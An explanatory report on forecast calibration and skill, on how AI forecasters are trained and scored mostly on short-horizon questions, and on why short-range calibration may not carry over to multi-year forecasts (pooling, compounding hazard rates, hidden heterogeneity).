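# Does calibration learned on quickly resolving questions transfer to long-horizon forecasts?

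## What do calibration, skill and horizon mean?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls before June. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and forecasting tournaments now collect them on elections, wars, prices and technology. Many entrants are AI systems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best of these now equal or beat top human forecasters on the usual kinds of question, but Wilson (2026) still found professionals ahead in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, though not by a significant margin.

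Forecasting questions usually resolve soon, meaning that their outcomes become known. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in spring 2026 with 297 scored questions, all resolving between January and May of that year. But people also want forecasts about things that take years, such as whether a country will acquire nuclear weapons or whether a new technology will become cheap. If a forecaster with an excellent record on questions of a week or a month gives an 80% chance to an event five years away, nobody can check that number soon. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about borders and nuclear weapons, and had to wait until 2022 for the last of the 25-year outcomes.

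A forecast's horizon, which weather forecasters call lead time, is the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome. The question is how far good performance at short horizons carries over to long ones. Good performance includes both calibration and skill, and a forecaster can keep one while losing the other.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says 70% on 200 occasions, the event should happen on about 140 of them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition: for every probability p the forecaster states, the event happens in 100·p percent of the cases given that probability. Weather forecasters call this reliability.

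Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. One 80% forecast that fails proves very little, since a forecaster who says 80% expects the event not to happen one time in five. For this reason, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, the World Meteorological Organization's online guide to checking forecasts, recommends verifying forecasts in sets.

The commonest way to score such a set goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A 90% forecast earns (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time always gets 0.25. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain"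 and for "no rain", which doubles everything. The figures from his paper below are halved to fit the modern scale.)

Squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the event's true chance is p and the forecaster states f. The expected score is then

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other part, (f − p)², is smallest when f equals p, so moving a forecast from p towards zero or one worsens the score on average. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to improve his score with unjustified zeros and ones.

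### Skill and the base rate

A low Brier score can simply mean that the questions were easy. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who says 2% every time will score about 0.02, which looks superb and requires no insight into any particular case. So forecasters measure skill, the improvement in score over a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score).

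Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts no better than the reference have a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have a negative skill. The usual reference is the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event. For weather variables it is called climatology, and the US Climate Prediction Center often takes it from a thirty-year average (*Skill Score Explanation*).

Brier's paper gives a real example in which a forecaster stated a probability of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. The forecasts scored 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the skill was 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.22, so a slightly wrong base rate worsens the score only a little.

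Raw scores are hard to interpret without this comparison. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four older Claude models only the text of prediction-market questions. On questions resolving after mid-2025, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But forecasting the base rate scored about 0.216 on the same questions, so the models' skill was only 0.11 to 0.15.

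### What goes into the score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + outcome uncertainty − discrimination.

To compute them, put all forecasts with the same stated probability in one group.

Calibration error is the average squared difference between the probability stated for each group of forecasts and the fraction of those events that happened. Larger groups get more weight, and an error of zero means perfect calibration.

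Outcome uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends on the questions, not the forecaster. It peaks at 0.25, when half the events happen, and shrinks as events become very rare or very common.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Its term in the formula is the average squared difference between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate. A forecaster who can separate likely events from unlikely ones has groups with very different frequencies, which makes this term large. The formula subtracts the term, so better discrimination lowers the score. Murphy called it "resolution", which can be confused with the resolving of questions.

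Take ten questions, five of which end in a yes. Here are three ways to forecast them.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Outcome uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% on five questions, of which four happen; 20% on the other five, of which one happens | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 100% and 0% on those same two groups | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

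The forecaster who says 50% throughout has perfect calibration, because half of the events do happen. That forecaster also has no skill whatever, since the forecasts contain nothing beyond the base rate. The forecaster who says 100% and 0% has sorted the questions exactly as well as the one who says 80% and 20%, and loses points only through overconfidence. If the reference is the base rate of the questions at hand, Murphy's formula gives a compact expression for skill:

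skill = (discrimination − calibration error) ÷ outcome uncertainty.

So forecasts beat the base rate only when the forecaster's discrimination outweighs the calibration error.

Real forecasters differ in the same ways. Dimitriadis and colleagues broke down the scores of four institutions that forecast solar flares one day ahead in 2016 and 2017. The outcome uncertainty was 0.211. The Korean Space Weather Agency and Trinity College Dublin had similar scores, 0.184 and 0.193, for opposite reasons. The Korean forecasts were well calibrated (an error of 0.007) but discriminated poorly (0.035), while Dublin's were badly calibrated (0.034) but discriminated better (0.052).

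Dublin's fault is the easier one to correct. If events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time, a user can read later forecasts of "80%" as "60%". Brier suggested a similar correction for a series of 85 rain forecasts, in which the stated probabilities tracked the frequency of rain but the forecaster's scale needed adjusting. This kind of relabelling does not improve discrimination, because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged. Someone also has to learn the right relabelling from past outcomes, which are scarce at long horizons.

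### Calibration and skill can part company

Whether calibration transfers to long horizons is therefore a separate question from whether skill does. Suppose that 40% of the events in a set of five-year questions will happen, and that two forecasters both did very well on one-month questions.

Suppose a forecaster who is calibrated and skilled on short-horizon questions recognises that five years is a long time and gives every five-year question a 40% chance. If 40% of the events happen, the forecaster is still perfectly calibrated but has lost all skill at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. A planner could use these forecasts to estimate roughly how many of the events will happen, but not which ones.

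The other forecaster still says 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the rest. In the 90% group 60% of the events happen, and in the 10% group 20% do. The forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones, with a discrimination of 0.04. But the calibration error is 0.05, so the Brier score is 0.25, while always forecasting the base rate would score 0.24. Skill is slightly negative even though the forecasts carry information. Replacing 90% with 60% and 10% with 20% would lower the Brier score to 0.20.

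The forecaster who says 40% on everything also needed some luck or knowledge to pick 40%. Stating the base rate guarantees calibration only if it is the base rate of the period being forecast. Tetlock and colleagues say their own base-rate reference had an unfair advantage because it used the frequencies of change that later occurred, which no observer in 1988 or 1997 could have known. The recent base rate is usually a fair guide to the next week, but over 25 years even the "no skill" forecast requires a judgement about how much the world will change.

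### How a pooled record can hide failure

Suppose a forecaster says 80% on each of 1,000 questions, 950 with short horizons and 50 with long ones. The event happens in 770 of the short-horizon questions and 30 of the long-horizon ones. That makes 800 events in 1,000, so the record as a whole looks perfectly calibrated, even though the long-horizon events happened only 60% of the time.

The short-range and long-range errors are ten events each, in opposite directions, so they cancel in the total. At 80%, 760 of the 950 short-range events should have happened, and 770 did, which is a frequency of 81%. Of the 50 long-range events, 40 should have happened but only 30 did, which is a frequency of 60% and an error of 20 percentage points. The Brier score is 0.154 on the short-range questions, 0.28 on the long-range ones and 0.16 overall. The forecaster would have scored better on the long-range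 questions by saying 50% every time.

The example uses convenient numbers, but pooling works the same way with others. A pooled frequency is an average over horizons, weighted by the number of questions at each horizon. WMO's guide warns that pooling can hide variations in performance and skew the results towards the most commonly sampled conditions. In a record made up mostly of quickly resolving questions, the short horizons almost entirely determine the pooled result.

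The property that matters for a long-range forecast is calibration at each horizon. For every stated probability p and every horizon h,

P(event happens | forecast = p, horizon = h) = p.

Pooled calibration is the same condition applied to all forecasts together, regardless of horizon. A forecaster who is calibrated at every horizon is calibrated overall, but the converse isn't always true, as the 1,000 questions show. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a similar condition, "multicalibration", which requires calibration within each of many subgroups as well as overall. The subgroups can be defined by horizon, which is the obvious choice if the forecasts that matter are all at one end of the range of horizons.

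This kind of cancellation is common, at least among models that forecast series of numbers such as traffic speeds or pollution levels. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 such models on 55 datasets. Each model predicted several steps ahead, and the researchers measured calibration error both with all steps pooled and step by step. The step-by-step error was larger in 98% of model-dataset pairs, by 40% on average. It can never be smaller, because pooling lets errors of opposite sign cancel. The tasks were short-term, so these figures don't show how large the difference would be over years, but the part of the error hidden by pooling did grow when the researchers lengthened the horizon.

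Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in a setting further from forecasting. They recorded AI agents' confidence that they would succeed at successive points in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents were overconfident only late in the task, and pooling the points hid this.

A single correction for all horizons can't fix the problem either. In the 1,000-question example, reading "80%" as "60%" corrects the long-range forecasts but makes the short-range ones wrong by 21 points. Any value in between splits those 21 points between the two horizons. The time-series study proves more generally that no single correction can bring the average step-by-step error below half of the error that pooling had concealed. In that study, a correction fitted to early data and tested on later data reduced the pooled error by 37% but the step-by-step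 error by only 19%.

Pooling can also make forecasts look skilful when they are not. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two small islands with unpredictable weather, where the best possible forecast is each island's climatology. They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures and forecasts for each island, then scored both islands' forecasts together on whether the temperature was above zero. The standard formulas gave positive skill scores, which rose as the islands' average temperatures were set further apart. The formulas compared the forecasts with a single pooled base rate of 50%, and the forecasts beat it only because they reflected the difference between the islands' climates.

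Pooling questions with different horizons can make a forecaster look skilled just for knowing the base rates, because an event is more likely to happen within five years than within a month. Suppose that 5% of one-month questions and 40% of five-year questions resolve yes, and that a record contains equally many of each. A forecaster who looks only at the deadline and forecasts 5% or 40% accordingly has a skill of 0.18 against the pooled base rate, but zero against the base rate for each horizon. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group against its own base rate, then averaging the scores if a single number is needed.

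When a record is split, each part must still contain enough questions to test calibration. Fifty are enough to detect the miscalibration in the example. If 80% had been the right probability for each question, and the questions were independent, 30 or fewer events would have happened only about one time in a thousand. With six events from ten long-range questions, the observed frequency would still have been 60%, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a result at least that low about one time in eight.

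## On what horizons are AI forecasters trained and scored?

Developers train AI forecasters mostly on questions that resolve a few days to about three months after the forecast. Most results on the best-known public benchmark fall in the same range, and its longest horizon with any outcomes so far is one year.

### How outcome-based training works

A language model first learns by predicting text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but little practice at stating well-calibrated probabilities. Outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning, comes afterwards. The model makes many forecasts, a program scores them against what happened, and training makes the higher-scoring forecasts more likely. To avoid a long wait for outcomes, developers use events that are already over but that happened after the model's training data ends.

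The questions come from dated news or from prediction markets. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, started with about 248,000 news articles. One language model drafted up to three questions per article. Another discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer, kept the best of the rest, and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. The 52,183 questions that passed all the filters, out of roughly 745,000 drafts, make up the OpenForesight training set. A typical question of this kind is who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025.

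In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) froze a news archive at a chosen date, had a model write yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, and had a second model look up the answers in later news. Writing the questions first keeps the outcome from influencing which questions get asked.

Prediction markets supply forecasting questions and their answers. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,568 events from Polymarket, where people trade contracts on real events and a contract's price serves as the crowd's probability estimate.

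The developers then choose a forecast date and hide everything published after it, because a model that sees a later article may find the answer in it. This fault is known as leakage. In Forecast-Dojo, a model can search 18.8 million news articles, but the search returns only those dated on or before the forecast date. Chandak and colleagues were more cautious and cut off the evidence a month before resolution.

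Next, the model forecasts the same question several times. Its output is partly random, so the reasoning and the final probability vary between attempts. Turtel and colleagues sampled four forecasts per question. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16, and their model also ran its own searches before each forecast.

The usual reward is the Brier score with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. (Turtel and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily.) Training then compares each forecast's reward with the mean for that question. Suppose a model gives an event chances of 60%, 80% and 90% on three attempts:

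| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Difference from mean (−0.07) | Reward if it does not | Difference from mean (−0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.03 | −0.64 | −0.04 |
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.06 | −0.81 | −0.21 |

If the event happens, training makes the reasoning behind the 90% forecast and, to a lesser extent, the 80% forecast more likely, and the reasoning behind the 60% forecast less likely. If the event does not happen, training makes only the reasoning behind the 60% forecast more likely.

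After a yes, the 90% forecast gets the highest reward even if the true chance was 80%, so a single outcome can reward overconfidence. The rewards favor the accurate forecast only over many questions. If events like this one happen 80% of the time, the 80% forecast beats the mean by 0.017 on average and the 90% forecast by only 0.007, while the 60% forecast falls short by 0.023. The model therefore learns calibration as an average over its training questions. If all of those resolve within weeks, nothing in the rewards directly corrects overconfidence about events years away.

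The comparison with the mean can also distort what the model learns, because the standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, divides each difference by the spread of the rewards in its group. In the example, the rewards are almost three times as spread out when the answer is no as when it is yes, so the division shrinks the differences much more after a no. With a true chance of 80%, the 90% forecast would then gain more on average than the 80% forecast (0.42 against 0.27), and the model would learn to be overconfident.

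Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained models with and without this division. Using a logarithmic reward, they got Brier scores of 0.687 without it and 0.779 with it, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2. The models picked the right outcome about equally often, and the division mostly harmed calibration. Chandak and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues also leave the division out.

The training works well at the horizons it covers when it is done properly. Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 Metaculus questions held out from training. Its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

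Ye, Zhang and colleagues also tested where such gains come from. When they gave their trained model and the original model the same articles, the trained model scored better by about 0.06. When they kept the forecasting model the same and replaced the articles the original model had found with those the trained model had found, scores improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. That skill may well depend on the horizon, since a news report that nearly settles a question for next week may be weak evidence about the same question in five years.

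### How short are the training horizons?

The table below gives horizons for the main training sets. It includes another set of Polymarket questions, which *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used to train a model that searches the web. The last row is ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for scoring forecasters.

| Data | Source | Size | Horizon |
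|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight | Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 questions from news | Evidence ends one month before resolution |
| Future-as-Label | Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 training questions from news | Days to several weeks |
| Forecast-Dojo | Ye, Wang and colleagues | 1,568 market events, 6,122 forecasts | At least 2 days, at most 9 months |
| AlphaBet (a subset of Forecast-Dojo) | Ye, Zhang and colleagues | 1,028 training events, 3,965 forecasts | Median 8 days in training, 10 in validation, 6 in testing |
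| Polymarket questions for web search | Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 training questions | 7 to 90 days |
| ForecastBench | Karger and colleagues | A new question set every two weeks | 7 days to 10 years, with outcomes so far up to 1 year |

In AlphaBet, half of the training forecasts had eight days or less to run. Forecast-Dojo leaves out the last two days before an event closes. Afifi and colleagues required horizons of at least a week and at most about three months, and the horizons in Future-as-Label reach several weeks. AI forecasters are often said to learn from questions that resolve in "hours or days". "Days" is a fair description of AlphaBet, but "hours" doesn't fit any of these sets.

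OpenForesight's horizon is harder to determine. The articles stop a month before resolution, but the question itself may contain more recent news. For example, the background to the Ukrainian question mentions that parliament has scheduled a vote, so a model that reads it is probably forecasting less than a month ahead.

The training method keeps horizons short because questions must resolve after the model's knowledge ends and before training begins, so no horizon can be longer than the gap between the two. AlphaBet started from a model released in late July 2025, and its training forecasts date from August 2025 to February 2026, so the longest horizon it could have covered was seven months. To train on five-year questions this way, a developer would need a model with no knowledge of the past five years.

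Markets also offer many short questions. Ye, Wang and colleagues began with 13,920 Polymarket events that opened and closed between March and May 2026, and 45% of them lasted less than eight days. They dropped the short events because they wanted to revisit each event several times. But they also dropped every event that was open on 1 March, the boundary between their training and test periods. This keeps the two sets separate, but it removes long-running events in particular.

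The method for choosing forecast dates further reduces the share of long-horizon forecasts. The number of forecasts per event is the square root of the number of available days, rounded, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. An event with nine available days gets three forecasts and one with 100 gets ten, so long events don't dominate the data. The ten forecasts for a 100-day event are spread over its life, so about half of them have fewer than 50 days to run.

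Even within this range, the published scores don't separate results by horizon. Turtel and colleagues report a single average calibration gap of 0.06 for their model on 500 questions like those in its training set. The gap could be larger on the questions that took several weeks to resolve.

### What has ForecastBench been able to score?

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, nominally covers a much wider range of horizons. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Each round now has 500 questions of two kinds.

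Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data on armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and similar series. For each one, forecasters give separate probabilities for eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, then one, three, five and ten years. The other half are market questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other platforms. For each of these, forecasters give a single probability that the event will happen, however long the question takes to resolve.

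The first round was in July 2024, so by December 2026 outcomes could exist for only five of the eight horizons, the longest of them one year. The first three-year outcomes are due in July 2027, five-year outcomes in 2029 and ten-year outcomes in 2034. Karger and colleagues presented results for the four horizons up to 180 days. Those results included market questions that were still open, which the benchmark scored against the crowd's latest forecast, so a good score on those questions meant agreement with the crowd.

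New AI systems have even shorter records. A system enters the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts. By then, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts and its forecasts on market questions that finished early can have resolved.

The skew toward short horizons persists as a record grows. Suppose a system submits 26 rounds of forecasts, one every two weeks for a year. By the end of the year, all 26 rounds have 7-day outcomes, 24 have 30-day outcomes, 20 have 90-day outcomes, 14 have 180-day outcomes, and one has one-year outcomes. If each round contains the same number of dataset questions, 59% of the resolved forecasts have horizons of a month or less, and about 1% have a horizon of a year.

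### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting. In the first round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the best model (lower is better).

Two years later the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system led the AI entries and was the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

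"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because a small sample can hide a real difference. For Cassi the test gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a difference at least as large would arise 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute also warned that many of the uncertainty intervals overlap substantially, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

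Its other main caveat is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objected more strongly in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement. It complained that constantly improving machines were competing against a snapshot of forecasts from people who had worked largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news comes in.

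The ForecastBench result is unlikely to come only from an outdated human score, because AI systems have also nearly tied with current human forecasters in Metaculus's tournaments. The humans in those tournaments are professionals who answer the same questions as the AI systems, at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, they beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. By summer 2026, Wilson reports, their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

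The Metaculus result does not address the other objection, which concerns horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, pointed out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly dataset questions and those with the shortest horizons. The July announcement did not change that. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026. If it made its forecasts then, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have resolved by mid-July.

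The superforecasters' record is older, so it extends to one year. The difficulty adjustment can correct for one forecaster having had harder questions than another, but it can't show how an AI system would have done at a horizon where none of its forecasts have resolved yet. The July result therefore supports parity only over weeks and perhaps a few months.

The market questions show a similar selection. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, counts 90 market questions in the superforecasters' 2024 round. By August 2026, 57 of them had resolved, and these carry as much weight in the superforecasters' overall score as 521 resolved dataset forecasts. The other 33, which presumably include most of the slowest questions, had not yet contributed to the score.

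The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would replace the two-year-old human forecasts. No results seem to be out as of early December, and Alexander was still citing the July comparison on 19 November. The new round would settle much of the argument about the outdated human scores, but its first results will again come from the questions with the shortest horizons.

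### How much of the skill comes from market prices?

ForecastBench's prompts for market questions can include the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and a model can do well by repeating that price. The institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

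Dominus estimated how much seeing the market price improves forecasts. ForecastBench runs its baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. The benchmark's index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always saying 50%. The baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the price in the prompt. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against a tougher standard, the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

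Cassi's May entry and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to take the uncorrected p-values seriously. They suggest that both sets of forecasts contained information that the price did not. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some referred to it when explaining their forecasts.

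A high score on market questions doesn't prove that a system copied the market price, because good forecasters often agree. Half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would end up near the price. Copying can't explain the AI systems' results on dataset questions, which have no market price. But the institute thinks language models may have an advantage on those questions, which reward looking up data and working out base rates.

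Afifi and colleagues saw the same dependence in their experiment. When models could look up the market price, their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, close to the crowd's 0.189, and none reliably beat the crowd. Hiding the price worsened the scores of the commercial models, which were already some months old, by 0.055 to 0.075. That change was several times larger than any training effect the researchers measured.

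The researchers therefore hid the price during training, so that the model could earn rewards only through its own research and background knowledge. The trained model slightly outperformed all four commercial models in the test without prices, but its score of 0.254 was slightly worse than the score from always forecasting 50%. The questions were hard by design, since the researchers had kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%.

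A forecaster that relies on the market price gets its calibration from the crowd, which is possible only where people are actively trading. Many questions about the next five or ten years have no market. For those, a system's scores without the price are the better guide, but those scores also come from questions that resolved within months.

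## Why might calibration at short range fail to hold at long range?

Because calibration belongs to a set of forecasts, a good record on one-month questions carries over to five-year questions only if events that get the same probability happen equally often at both horizons. For every stated probability p,

P(event happens | forecast = p, one month) = P(event happens | forecast = p, five years).

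Calibration can carry over even when the questions differ. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) studied classifiers (programs that assign probabilities to categories) when the mix of inputs changes but the same evidence still implies the same chance. They proved that the observed frequency at each stated probability stays the same if and only if the cases given that probability have the same average true chance before and after the change. In their example, a classifier gives 75% to two kinds of case that both have a true chance of 50%. One kind is more common in the old data and the other in the new data, so the classifier is overconfident by 25 points in both.

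A longer horizon is a harder case because the same evidence no longer implies the same chance. A government that has just lost its majority might have a 5% chance of falling this week and a 95% chance of falling within five years. A record of one-week questions doesn't test whether a forecaster can get from the first number to the second. If we count the deadline as part of the evidence, the same evidence does imply the same chance, but the short-range record then has no cases with the relevant evidence, because all its deadlines are short.

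Multicalibration, which means calibration within many subgroups, helps only if the record includes some long-range questions. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that a forecaster who is calibrated across enough subgroups stays roughly calibrated when the mix of those subgroups changes, but the guarantee weakens for subgroups that were rare to begin with. The proof covers forecasts of quantiles, which are levels that outcomes should stay below a stated fraction of the time. Suppose no subgroup adds more than 0.001 to the error of the whole record. If five-year questions make up 5% of the record, the error among them is at most 0.02. If they make up 0.1%, the limit is 1, which is no guarantee.

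### Small errors compound

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen at least once before a deadline. The hazard rate is the probability that it happens in one period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate f is the same in every period, the event fails to happen T times in a row with probability (1 − f)^T, so the chance that it happens is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which compounds to 63.4% over a century.

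If an event's true hazard rate is 1% a month and a forecaster says 2%, the one-month error is only one percentage point. It would take about 400 independent questions for the gap between the forecasts and the observed frequency to reach two standard errors. With 100 questions, the forecaster expects two events and will usually see none, one or two, which is too close to the forecast to reveal the error.

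Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance of happening each month when the true chance is 1%. Over 60 months, the forecast compounds to 70% and the true chance to 45%, so a 1-point error grows to 25 points without any new mistake. The error adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score at one month and 0.06 at five years. Outcome-based training on one-month questions would therefore barely penalize an error that matters a great deal at five years.

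In this example, the gap between the forecast and the true chance peaks at a little under six years, then shrinks because both probabilities approach 100%. After 25 years, the forecast is 99.8% and the true chance is 95%. The error is therefore largest at horizons where the outcome is still in doubt.

Two mistakes can also cancel. Tetlock and colleagues point out that forecasters who start too high may still be accurate at long range if they raise their forecasts too little as the horizon lengthens. In the example, someone who says 2% for one month and 45% for five years would be exactly right at five years, but only because the two errors cancel. A good long-range score on a few questions is weak evidence that a forecaster understands how risk accumulates.

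### Hidden differences between cases

Even a perfectly calibrated short-range forecast can give the wrong long-range probability when compounded. Suppose half the cases in a group have no risk of an event and the other half have a 2% risk each month. A forecaster who can't tell them apart gives every case a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated at one month. Compounding that forecast over five years gives 45%. But by then the event will have happened in 70% of the risky cases and none of the safe ones, so the true figure is 35%.

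The forecaster wrongly treats 1% as the rate for every month. The risky cases have their events early and leave the group, so safe cases make up a growing share of those that remain. After five years, the hazard rate among the remaining cases is only 0.46% a month. Whenever constant hazard rates differ between cases, compounding their average overstates the long-run risk.

Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. This decline could appear even if no individual became less likely to reoffend, provided there were two groups with different constant hazard rates, the reformed and the incorrigible. In their illustration, 80% of people have a constant rate of 6% per period and 20% have a constant rate of 1%. The overall rate starts at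 5% and falls to about 1.4% after 75 periods.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that uncertainty about a single constant hazard rate has the same result as differences between cases, because each period without the event is evidence that the rate is low. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every possible rate as equally likely. After n periods without the event, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it happens in the next one. After 98 quiet months, that is 1% for the next month. Compounding that 1% over five years would again give 45%, but the rule gives 38%. The forecaster should expect to lower the monthly figure as quiet months pass, and a five-year forecast has to account for that in advance.

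Hazard rates can rise as well as fall. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026), a study of borrowers leaving a pool of mortgages, gives a formula that covers both directions:

change in the group's hazard rate = average change in individual hazard rates − variance of the hazard rates among those remaining.

Differences between cases always pull the group's rate down, because the variance is never negative. But the group's rate still rises if the individual rates rise quickly enough.

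Corporate bonds provide examples of both. Rating agencies grade companies by how likely they are to default on their debts, from AAA at the top to CCC/C near the bottom. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) contains average default rates from 1981 to 2024. Suppose a forecaster knows the one-year default rate for each rating and compounds it to five years:

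| Rating at the start | Defaulted within one year | One-year rate compounded to five years | Defaulted within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.7% | 1.36% |
| BB | 0.56% | 2.8% | 5.75% |
| B | 2.93% | 13.8% | 15.60% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 78.0% | 46.53% |

Compounding overstates the five-year risk of CCC/C companies by 31 percentage points and understates the risk of BBB and BB companies by about half. It is fairly accurate for B companies, so checking only those would miss both errors.

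The weakest CCC/C companies default quickly, and the group's hazard rate falls from 26% in the first year to about 4% in the fifth. Hidden differences between the companies probably don't explain the whole decline, since 13% of them earn an upgrade to B within a year, and their individual risk may have fallen. BBB companies start out healthy and have more room to deteriorate. Fewer than 4% have slipped to BB or below after one year, but about 9% have after five, and the hazard rate rises from 0.14% in the first year to 0.35% in the fifth.

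Ord's model of AI agents had the same problem. He had suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, which would make success on long tasks predictable from success on short ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that the chance of failure falls as a task proceeds. For an agent that succeeds half the time at a given task length, the constant-rate model therefore underestimates success on longer tasks and overestimates it on shorter ones. On a task four times as long, it implies 6% success, while a curve with the typical rate of decline in Hamilton's analysis implies about 20%. On a task a quarter as long, the constant rate implies 84% and the declining one about 74%.

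Ord warns that two declining curves fit the data about equally well but imply task lengths for 99% reliability that differ by a factor of 20. Anyone who fits a curve to forecasts of up to three months and extends it to five years faces the same problem.

### "Nothing changes" and other rules that expire

Some forecasters don't compound at all and instead assume that things mostly stay as they are, a rule that is hard to beat over a week. Wilson included this rule in a prompt for forecasting bots, telling the model to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

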